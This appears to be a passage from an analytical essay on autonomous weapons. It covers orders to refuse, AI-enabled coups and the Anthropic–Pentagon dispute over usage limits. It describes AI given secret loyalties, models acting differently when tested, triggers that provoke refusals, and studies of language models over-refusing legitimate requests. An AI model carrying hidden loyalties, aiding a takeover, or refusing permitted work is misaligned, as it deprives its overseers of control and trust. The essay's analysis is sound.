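Letting the weapon refuse also preserves a check that would otherwise be lost when machines replace soldiers. On the day of the Kafr Qasim killings, officers with the same order in neighbouring villages let the workers go home. If an unlawful order needs ten people to carry it out, and each independently has an even chance of refusing, all ten will obey about 1 in 1,000 such orders. A machine that refuses 95% of unlawful orders will obey 50 in 1,000. Soldiers' decisions are far from independent, because they watch what the others do, and many of Calley's men joined in at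 My Lai. Still, an army that replaces ten soldiers with a drone that never refuses loses this check completely.

#### Coups

People's ability to refuse orders also protects governments. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, KGB commandos balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, many of whom may refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of these people.

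They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly make military and government AI loyal to himself. Someone with access to a system's development could give it a secret loyalty that its users don't notice. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan and carry out a takeover.

The idea that a weapon should simply follow its commander has a serious problem. If every drone does what its commander wants, and every commander obeys the president, the president controls the drones. Commanders can still refuse orders, but there are far fewer of them than soldiers, and a president could replace them or send commands directly to the machines.

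Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that military AI should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. They recommend spreading control over it widely enough that no small group can use it to take power, and having independent experts test it for secret loyalties. They also want developers and governments to write these requirements into the rules for how AI systems behave and the contracts under which governments use them.

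American officers have a version of the first safeguard because, as Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 21* points out, they swear their oath to the Constitution and not to the head of state. But in November 2025, President Trump called it seditious for six members of Congress to tell troops that they could refuse unlawful orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Has It Wrong* (2025). A government that objects to telling soldiers about this duty is unlikely to buy weapons designed to refuse unlawful orders.

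A weapon would also have to recognise a coup before it could refuse to join one. After a disputed election, both sides may claim to be the lawful government, and a drone that refuses one side's orders helps the other. A weapon that respects rules could still end up serving a successful usurper, who makes new ones. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether language models would help people get around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, even though the requests posed no separate danger. The cases were synthetic and not specifically military, but they suggest that a model trained to respect rules may do so regardless of who made them.

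A plotter with the power to make weapons refuse orders could use it to disarm the government. Spreading control more widely is therefore a better safeguard than relying on the weapons' political judgment. For example, a country could require approval from two separate commands before any armed drone operates over its own territory, a safeguard that works even if the drone cannot recognize a coup.

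### The case against refusal

A machine's mistakes are more dangerous than a soldier's because every copy makes them. Suppose that each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing an order, independently of the others. On average ten will refuse, and the remaining 990 can usually manage without them. If 1,000 drones run the same software and get the same order in the same circumstances, there is a 99% chance that they all obey and a 1% chance that they all refuse. The average is the same, but an army can plan for the loss of ten soldiers much more easily than for the sudden loss of its whole fleet. (The same is true of crimes. If the software fails to recognise some kind of unlawful order, every drone will carry it out.)

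An enemy could also provoke refusals deliberately. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) reports that outsiders can already do this to language models that look up documents, and that the triggers can carry over from one model to another. An army could reduce this risk by using several different models, but it would then have more software to test and a less predictable force.

Refusing an order can also get people killed. If an air-defence battery wrongly refuses to shoot down a missile, the missile can hit its target. Arkin's preference for erring on the side of not firing makes sense if holding fire is safe, but holding fire is much less safe for soldiers about to be overrun.

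### How many refusals would be mistaken

If unlawful orders were rare, most of the orders that even an accurate system refused would be lawful. Suppose that 1 order in 1,000 is unlawful, and that the system refuses 95% of unlawful orders and 5% of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, 100 are unlawful, and the system refuses 95 of them. It also refuses 4,995 of the 99,900 lawful orders, so about 98% of its 5,090 refusals are mistaken.

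In general, if *u* is the share of orders that are unlawful, *s* the share of unlawful orders that the system refuses and *f* the share of lawful orders that it refuses, then

*share of refusals that are mistaken* = *f* × (1 − *u*) / [*f* × (1 − *u*) + *s* × *u*].

Because lawful orders are so common, *f* matters far more than *s*. Limiting refusal to obvious cases, as the human rule does, lowers *f*. The table uses invented figures to compare the broad setting with two narrower ones.

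| What the system refuses | Unlawful orders refused, out of 100 | Lawful orders refused, out of 99,900 | Refusals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything suspicious (*s* = 95%, *f* = 5%) | 95 | 4,995 | 98% |
| Probable violations (*s* = 80%, *f* = 0.1%) | 80 | 100 | 56% |
| Only obvious crimes (*s* = 60%, *f* = 0.01%) | 60 | 10 | 14% |

The best setting depends on which orders are refused, not just on the percentage of refusals that are mistaken. Compared with the narrowest setting, which refuses only obvious crimes, the broad setting stops 35 more unlawful orders but blocks 4,985 more lawful ones, or about 142 for each additional unlawful order stopped. Massacres, which could justify blocking that many routine patrols, are mostly among the 60 orders that even the narrowest setting refuses. The additional 35 are less obvious, and lawyers will disagree about many of them. The middle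 setting is a better compromise than the broad one, since it stops 20 more unlawful orders than the narrowest setting and blocks only about 90 more lawful ones.

The table leaves out another drawback of the broad setting. Officers who find that 98% of refusals are mistaken will soon stop taking them seriously and look for ways around all of them, including the 95 correct ones.

The result depends heavily on how common unlawful orders are. If half of a day's orders are unlawful, as they might be during a coup, only 5% of the broad setting's refusals are mistaken. The best setting for an ordinary day would therefore let through too many unlawful orders during a coup, but a machine would have to detect the coup before it could switch settings.

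### How often language models refuse soldiers

Researchers have begun to measure how often language models refuse legitimate military requests, and the rates vary widely between models. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans had written as realistic examples of what soldiers ask. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.3% and GPT 5.2 95.2%. Some models also deflected questions by changing the subject or answering only vaguely, which MiniMax M2 did 21.3% of the time.

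The veterans chose questions they expected models to refuse, so these rates are much higher than a soldier would see on an average day. FitzGerald and colleagues also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military language models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unsuitable.

Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) made nearly the opposite choice in *ARMOR 2025*. They gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law, rules of engagement and ethics, after screening the questions to avoid violence. No model refused more than 1.7% of them, and most refused none. The refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as whom soldiers may attack and how they must treat detainees. Terms like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to cause some of the refusals even after the screening. Johns and colleagues argue that refusing in such a case is harmful because it leaves the operator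 without help when the stakes are high.

Most models that Li and colleagues tested on war scenarios refused at rates between those found in the other two studies. The differences among the three studies probably come at least as much from the choice of questions as from the models. None of the studies gives a realistic value for *f*, because none used a representative sample of military orders. They also tested assistants that answer questions, and refusing to explain an ambush is different from refusing to fire. Still, the studies make it plausible that a weapon built on a general-purpose model could refuse lawful orders far more often than 1 time in 10,000, especially if the orders used violent language.

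### What happens after a refusal

The harm from a mistaken refusal depends partly on what happens next. The simplest design is a silent refusal, in which the weapon does nothing and sends no message. The commander cannot tell whether it has refused, broken down or lost its signal, and might send a second drone to do the same thing. A message that gives no reason is only slightly better. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 such refusals from the language model GPT-4o, 72% of which used the same sentence, an apology that it could not help with the request. The study contrasts these stock replies with the more varied and reasoned refusals of newer models. In the tests that Hernandez Delgado discusses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained 80% of its refusals, the highest share of any model.

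If the weapon gives its reasons for refusing an order, an honest commander can use them to correct a mistake. When a drone reports that its target is a hospital, he can check the coordinates and may find that either the map or his order is wrong. But a dishonest commander can use the reasons to get around the refusal. If the drone refuses to fire on villagers because they are civilians, he can enter them as fighters and try again. The system should therefore keep the original order and show it to anyone who reviews the second.

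Referring an order to a second officer gives the decision to someone who has more information than the machine and less stake in the attack than the commander. Dan Maurer, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, recommended something similar for people. According to AlterNet's *Top Joint Chiefs lawyer gives guidance on how to respond* (2025), he told CNN that military leaders should disobey an order if they are confident it is unlawful, and then report it through the chain of command. Johns and colleagues suggest a separate program that checks a language model's output against military doctrine and refers doubtful cases to a human.

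Suppose the second officer confirms 90% of the correct refusals and lifts 95% of the mistaken ones. With the broad setting, about 86 of the 100 unlawful orders stay blocked, compared with 60 if the machine refuses only obvious crimes on its own authority. The number of lawful orders blocked falls from 4,995 to about 250. The review causes delay, because the officer has to check 5,090 refused orders, nearly all of them lawful. He may also start lifting refusals without reading them. An officer who reports to the general who gave the order is a weak check on that general, so the reviewer should come from another command or the legal service.

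A logged override lets the commander force the weapon to act, but the system records who did it and why. Arkin's version requires two people to authorise it. An override is the fastest way to correct a mistaken refusal, and it keeps responsibility with a named person. But a log only deters people who expect someone to read it and punish them, so the leaders of a successful coup would have little to fear from it.

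These designs work better together. The weapon could refuse orders to commit any of a list of obvious crimes and give its reasons, and nobody could override the refusal. It could refer doubtful orders to an officer outside the chain of command, and allow a logged override if that officer could not be reached in time. The list would need to be very short, because nobody could quickly correct a mistake about anything on it.

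### Three orders at the bridge

The drone should obey Reed's original order to stop enemy vehicles on the east road. A reasonable commander could have given that order, so it is not manifestly unlawful. If the drone refused, it would be replacing Reed's judgment with that of whoever wrote its software.

If Reed orders the drone to kill everybody on the road so that nobody can warn the enemy, the drone should refuse. It should do so before launch, while it can still explain why and another officer can learn what Reed tried to do. Any doubtful part of an order also needs review before launch, because the drone will have no radio link in flight.

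In the third case, Reed has joined a coup, and the truck carries four soldiers on their way to defend the parliament. His order has the same wording as the first one. The drone detects armed men in a truck near a bridge but cannot tell that they are on the lawful side, so it strikes them. An officer in another command might have prevented this by refusing to approve the launch.

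## Should the state or the manufacturer set the limits?

A manufacturer can refuse certain military uses of its product by making that refusal a condition of sale, long before an officer has to decide whether to refuse a launch order. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, fought over two such conditions, first in private, then in the press, and finally in two courts. The dispute concerned a general-purpose model, but the makers of the bridge drone would face the same question of whether the firm that writes the software may restrict what Reed and Marsh do with it.

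### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard one of the two cases, sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance while these terms were in force.

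In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed offering Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued a memorandum on AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in all of the department's contracts for AI services. In a speech that month, reproduced in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), Hegseth said he wanted models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications".

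Under a contract that allows any lawful use, only the law restricts the military, and the maker's own policy no longer does. No treaty on the conduct of war requires a person to decide on each attack. The American requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, a policy that the Pentagon issued and can rewrite. Such a contract therefore does not by itself guarantee that a person decides anything between launch and strike.

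In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If that was true, the two sides disagreed less about what the military would do with Claude than about who could rule out such uses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits in his emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI makes things possible that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law.

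A military operation abroad worsened relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or about Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

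On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label that bars a company from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

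Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. The blogger thezvi prints the email in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* and concludes from it that only the wording on domestic surveillance was still unresolved. If so, the two sides were no longer divided over the limit on autonomous weapons.

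Other companies accepted the Pentagon's standard. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order. The agreement permits all lawful purposes but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Because the directive sets no minimum of human control, this clause adds little to what the Pentagon already forbade. OpenAI also provides its model only through the cloud, with its own safety software. Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. xAI and Google also accepted lawful-use terms for classified work.

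### Contract, training and deployment

A company can restrict a model's use in three places, and much of the argument in court was about which of them Anthropic had used or might use.

A limit in the contract is a promise by the buyer, and Anthropic's two conditions for the Pentagon were of this kind. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. If an officer had broken one, Anthropic could not have switched Claude off, and at most it might have found out later and sued.

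A limit set in training makes the model itself tend to refuse certain requests. It works without a contract or a radio link, and every copy of the model has it. It can also block users it was not meant to stop. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix this. National security agencies use a separate version, Claude Gov.

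Deployment limits are built into the software around the model or set by where the model runs. The commercial Claude has monitors that can intervene when they detect a harmful request. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. Anthropic cannot read these scores, and they have no effect on the model. OpenAI's decision to offer only a cloud service is also a deployment limit.

In his memorandum of 2 March, the only analysis behind the designation that Lin reviewed, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic's staff testified that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that a new version has to pass the Pentagon's tests before it replaces the old one. The government did not contest this. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's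 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* reports that Anthropic's lawyers told the appeals court Hegseth had retreated to a new "true concern", that the company might secretly train a future model to have limits that the Pentagon's tests would miss.

The second worry is more reasonable than the first. Nobody can determine a model's values by reading its code, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. But this is true of every supplier's models. Lin records that the government conceded Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

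### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had used two statutes, and a different court reviews each, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to do the same in April because it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

On 27 August, Lin issued the final ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the Constitution. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. She read this as a rule about covert acts, and held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had not explained why milder measures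 would not be enough, and Michael, who was then negotiating with Anthropic, had provided the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence.

She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The Pentagon had argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. Lin rejected this argument because the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years, and talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute reached the press. Trump and Hegseth had also attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in their announcements. She held that the government had violated due process as well, by acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond. Her ruling still allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude.

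On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in its case, which concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* quotes the different wording of this statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" does not imply a bad motive, and that Anthropic therefore manipulates how Claude works when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he thought them irrelevant to the statute.

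MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports his main factual point, that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude would "fail to engage", since Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Lin's finding that the company could not enforce its terms technologically can also be true, because Lin was describing the model that the Pentagon already had, and a company could train the same terms into its next one.

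| | Judge Lin (California) | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct at issue | sabotage and other subversion | any manipulation, whatever the motive |
| Reason for the government's action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Due process | the government had to hear Anthropic first | prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |

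The two readings of the statutes are compatible because they concern different laws. The findings on speech and due process are harder to reconcile. Lin reviewed more government actions, including the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on any dealings with Anthropic, which even the government's lawyers conceded had no basis in statute. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from defence procurement, for which a refused contract term is a more natural explanation. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott.

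The majority reads "manipulate" so broadly that it covers every major developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest a different meaning. The statute also requires the Secretary to find that excluding the product is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. These requirements protect a supplier only if courts examine the findings closely, and this majority treated weighing such risks as the Secretary's job.

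Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. In her view, Congress meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and the ruling leaves a contractor to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

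Most of the outside groups that filed briefs sided with Anthropic. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from former service secretaries, 149 former judges, Catholic moral theologians, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing for themselves. Only Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute supported the government. The imbalance is weak evidence about who was right, since trade associations would dislike a broad power to exclude their members.

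On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", that Hegseth bypassed the statute's safeguards, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents on due process, and that the judges ignored evidence of retaliation (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government answered on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse still expected the full court to grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

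Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons should be limited or who should set the limits. A government can have the legal power to exclude a supplier and still be wrong to want unrestricted use.

### The state's claim

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". This accusation relies on an argument from democratic authority.

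1. People whom the voters can remove should decide how a democracy's armed forces use force.
2. The president and the officials he appoints are such people, and a company's executives are not.
3. A condition on how the armed forces may use a product is a decision about the use of force.

It follows that the state should set the conditions. Amodei accepted the first premise, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The second premise is true, but it leaves out Congress, which also represents voters and could write rules on autonomous weapons that bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers. A clause that the Secretary introduces by memorandum has less democratic authority than a statute would.

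The third premise is the doubtful one. A firm that refuses to sell software for autonomous weapons does not stop the army from having them, because the army can buy the software elsewhere or write its own. Hegseth said he had many other vendors. The premise is true when the army has no good substitute and cannot get one in time. If only one company's model could reliably tell a farm truck from an army truck, that company's conditions would in practice determine which attacks the army could make. So the argument is strongest against a supplier the state can't replace, and the state can avoid depending on one by keeping several.

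The argument from accountability is that whoever sets a limit should have to answer for the results. If the bridge is lost because of a limit in the drone's software, Reed's superiors will question him, and legislators may question them. Nobody can question the software company in the same way. Thayer makes this argument for AFPI, saying that the terms of war should come from "those most accountable to the American people". He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but he objects that Anthropic wanted to be embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto" as well.

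This is a good reason not to let a company direct operations. But it assumes that officials answer for what they permit, and outsiders can hold them to account only for what they can find out. The Pentagon has not published its new targeting doctrine, and not even Anthropic can see how the Pentagon uses Claude. When a company publishes a limit, people at least know what that limit is. That doesn't mean the company should set the limit, since its next chief executive could change it. Accountability is an argument for public, enforceable rules, and against secret discretion in a ministry as much as private discretion in a company.

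The state's most practical argument is that soldiers plan on their equipment working, and a supplier who can train refusals into it may make it fail at the worst moment. Lawfare considered the designation legally unsound but granted that, from the government's point of view, Claude raised "concerning vendor reliability issues". Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If his account is accurate, the proposal was a poor one for weapons, because an officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for the company to answer, and a drone without a communications link can't contact it at all.

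But a limit that works the same way every time makes a weapon unreliable only if its users don't know about it. An army can plan around a drone that will never fire without human approval, just as it plans around a drone with a range of 40 kilometres, but it cannot plan around a refusal that nobody disclosed or one that appears in some situations and not in others. Reliability also includes not attacking the wrong people. Amodei's statement that Claude was not ready for lethal autonomous warfare was itself a claim about reliability, and a contract for any lawful use does not make the model more accurate. The reliability argument therefore justifies thorough testing and a duty to disclose every trained limit, but not a ban on limits.

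### The manufacturer's claim

Amodei presented the two limits largely as technical advice. He wrote to Michael that they came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and that he was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in its own operations. The argument is that safe use depends on knowing how a model fails, and the people who trained it know this best, so they should decide what it may not do.

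The first two steps are plausible, but the Pentagon tests each model on situations like those in which it plans to use the model, without Anthropic's supervision. The developer may know more about the model, while the army knows more about the road, the enemy and the bridge. The last step does not follow even if the first two are true, because knowing about a danger is a reason to warn the buyer, who may still accept the risk. American law already works roughly like this. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor that builds equipment to the government's specifications can escape liability for a faulty design, but only if it told the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not.

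But a warning may not be enough. People ignore warnings when they are rushing to deploy a system or when the danger falls on somebody else, and the bystanders at the bridge cannot refuse the risk that Reed accepts on their behalf. A developer that knows its model confuses farmers with fighters may therefore be justified in declining to sell it for that purpose, as a pharmacist may decline to sell a drug for a use she knows is dangerous. A refusal on these grounds has to end when the model becomes accurate enough. Amodei's public statement described some uses as beyond "today's technology", which suggests a limit that could expire. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and a limit based on values could last however accurate the model became.

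That second reason belongs to a different argument, about the freedom not to take part. A person may decline to help with something she believes is wrong, even if it is legal. A company's owners and staff have the same freedom, and refusing to sell is one way to use it. On this view, Anthropic may refuse to sell without showing that autonomous weapons are wrong or that it understands war.

Thayer replies that Anthropic, rather than staying out, joined and then tried to control what the customer did. But the conditions were there from the beginning, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the reply is not a strong one. The freedom to refuse work does not include a right to the government's business. A pacifist printer may turn down an army's recruiting posters, but she cannot complain if the army takes its other printing elsewhere.

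So if a company refuses, the state may buy from someone else. It is much harder to justify forcing the company to supply the product, as Hegseth threatened to do, or telling other firms not to deal with it at all. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld falls between buying elsewhere and these harsher measures. Keeping Claude out of systems in which it might refuse a task is ordinary caution, but the label Hegseth used to do this marks a company as a threat to national security, which damages it well beyond the lost sales. Henderson's objection is persuasive as a matter of fairness, whatever "manipulate" means in the statute.

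The remaining argument is that a manufacturer can provide a check where the law lags behind. New technology permits harms that legislators did not foresee and may take years to address, while a company can restrict its product at once. This argument fits surveillance better than weapons, because the law of armed conflict already covers drone attacks. But that law does not specify how confidently a drone must identify a target or how many civilian deaths are acceptable, so it has gaps too. The danger of a coup strengthens the argument, because a plotter also has to win over a supplier that refuses to help.

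But a gap in the law does not give a company the authority to fill it. If Anthropic may build in more caution than the law requires, a company whose founder thinks the army too timid might claim the right to build in less. Letting makers only remove uses, never add them, would help keep their limits from making weapons more dangerous, but people can still die if a limit stops a weapon from protecting them. Company limits are also a weak check on the military, which can switch suppliers. After Trump broke with Anthropic, the Pentagon had an agreement with another supplier within a few hours. Such limits are therefore most defensible when they are narrow, public and in place only until a legislature decides the matter.

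### Whose limit applies at the bridge?

Suppose a company supplies the drone's software and knows from its own tests that the software is overconfident. When the drone reports a 0.9 probability that a truck like this one carries fighters, the truck does so only 60% of the time. The chance that the truck holds four civilians is 0.4, which adds 1.6 expected deaths to any strike, in addition to the expected bystander deaths. If stopping the fighters is still worth 10 points, the options score as follows.

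| Commander | Strike now | Wait, then strike | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed (*c* = 1) | 2.4 | 2.52 | 0 |
| Marsh (*c* = 5) | −12 | −1.8 | 0 |

When Reed and Marsh believed the figure was 0.9, Reed struck at once and Marsh waited. With the true figure, Reed waits and Marsh holds fire, though neither has changed their mind about what a civilian life is worth. The company improved both decisions, by each major's own standard, just by giving them the correct number. Its knowledge therefore gives it a strong duty to share what it knows, but little claim to set *c*.

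If the company had kept the identification threshold to itself and fixed it at 0.95, the drone would have held fire for both majors. That would have suited Marsh, but Reed would have lost the option he preferred and might have concluded that the drone was broken. A contract clause banning autonomous attacks would have left the drone able to strike, and Reed's army would have had to decide whether to comply. A cloud-only model could not have run on a drone without a link, but an officer could still have used it that morning to choose the road and the drone's settings.

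The company could also refuse to sell its software for this purpose. Whether that protects anybody on the road depends on its competitors. Suppose its software is accurate, so its reported 0.9 is correct, while a rival's software is overconfident. If the army buys from the rival, Reed strikes at once because of a false 0.9, and expected civilian deaths are 3.6, compared with 2.4 if he had used the company's software. If no rival can supply a working drone, the refusal prevents the strike, and Reed has to find another way to hold the bridge.

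## Do people outside the chain of command have a say?

Reed, his superiors and the company behind his software can influence what the drone does, but none of them will be on the road when it fires. Civilians in the war zone and the enemy combatants the drone is meant to stop may die there. The public at home pays for the weapon, and the lives of its soldiers may depend on how cautious the weapon is. Other states have a stake too, since a drone may stray across their border or a rival may copy it.

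### Bearing a risk and setting it

Outside war, people who bear a risk often get a say in it. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and a town usually holds a hearing before anyone builds a chemical plant next to its houses. The principle is that someone who endangers others for his own purposes owes them a say in how much danger is acceptable. Reed endangers the bystanders for the sake of his bridge, so he seems to owe them a say too.

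But if influence grew with risk, the enemy would also have a say. An immediate strike would kill an expected 3.6 fighters and 2.4 civilians, so the fighters in the truck would have more influence than all the civilians together, and they would use it to keep the drone on the ground. A weapon cannot serve the wishes of the people it exists to fight. Bystanders are hardly easier to represent, because they may disagree with each other. One may want Reed to hold the bridge because the other army burned down her village, while another may oppose the strike because her son is in the truck. Giving each of them a veto would rule out almost every attack near a town.

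So the people on the road cannot steer the weapon. They may still have a weaker claim, that whoever sets a risk must be able to justify its limits to those who bear it. A fighter has no good complaint against a drone that tries to stop him on his way to a battle, but he has one against a drone that shoots him after he has thrown down his rifle. (If McMahan is right and the fighter is resisting an unjust invasion, he can complain about the first drone too, though the law won't support him.)

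### What each group could claim

Civilians can already claim the protections of the law of armed conflict. They could also claim a way to supply information the weapon lacks. Aid organisations send armies the coordinates of their hospitals, and armies add these to their no-strike lists, which is about as close as outsiders come to putting a value into a weapon. The arrangement is fragile, since Médecins Sans Frontières had sent the American military the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz a few days before an American gunship destroyed it. An autonomous weapon could load the list automatically, but without a communications link it couldn't receive the location of a clinic that opened after launch. Survivors can also claim an investigation and compensation, and both are easier if the weapon records what it detected and which settings it used.

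Enemy combatants can claim a real chance to surrender, so they need to know what the other side will accept as surrender. In 2022 Ukraine published instructions for Russian soldiers on surrendering to a drone whose operator watched through its camera. An autonomous drone would need a signal that its software recognises, and its army would have to tell the enemy what the signal is. The enemy therefore has a right to know at least one of the weapon's settings. Some fighters would fake the signal to attack, which is a war crime, but armies have run the same risk with the white flag.

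Voters at home can claim a right to know what limits their army's weapons follow, and to change those limits through their legislature. But they represent the people at the bridge poorly, because they have reason to care more about their own soldiers than about strangers abroad. Other states can insist that the drone stay out of their territory and bargain over the rules that all armies follow. Only other states can turn their claims into binding law, so civilians abroad mostly depend on governments to make their case.

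### The Martens clause

Some lawyers think that the views of outsiders already have legal force. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. As a compromise, the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens proposed that in cases the treaty did not cover, people would remain under the protection of custom, humanity and the public conscience. Additional Protocol I repeats this provision, now called the Martens clause, using the phrases "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Similar wording appears in the preamble to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty under which states have been discussing autonomous weapons.

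Lawyers disagree about how much legal force the clause has. On a narrow reading, it restates that customary law still applies when a treaty has a gap. Others use its principles of humanity and conscience to interpret vague rules, such as the ban on "excessive" harm. On the widest reading, a weapon that offends the public conscience is illegal even if no other rule forbids it, and the philosopher Peter Asaro has suggested that autonomous weapons may be illegal for this reason. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* is close to the narrow reading, treating the clause as a reference to the general principles of the law of war. The International Court of Justice did not settle the disagreement in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not derive a complete ban on nuclear weapons from it.

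Anyone who relies on the widest reading also needs a way to find out what the public conscience dictates. The clause gives no method, so campaigners have turned to opinion polls.

### What people think of the weapons

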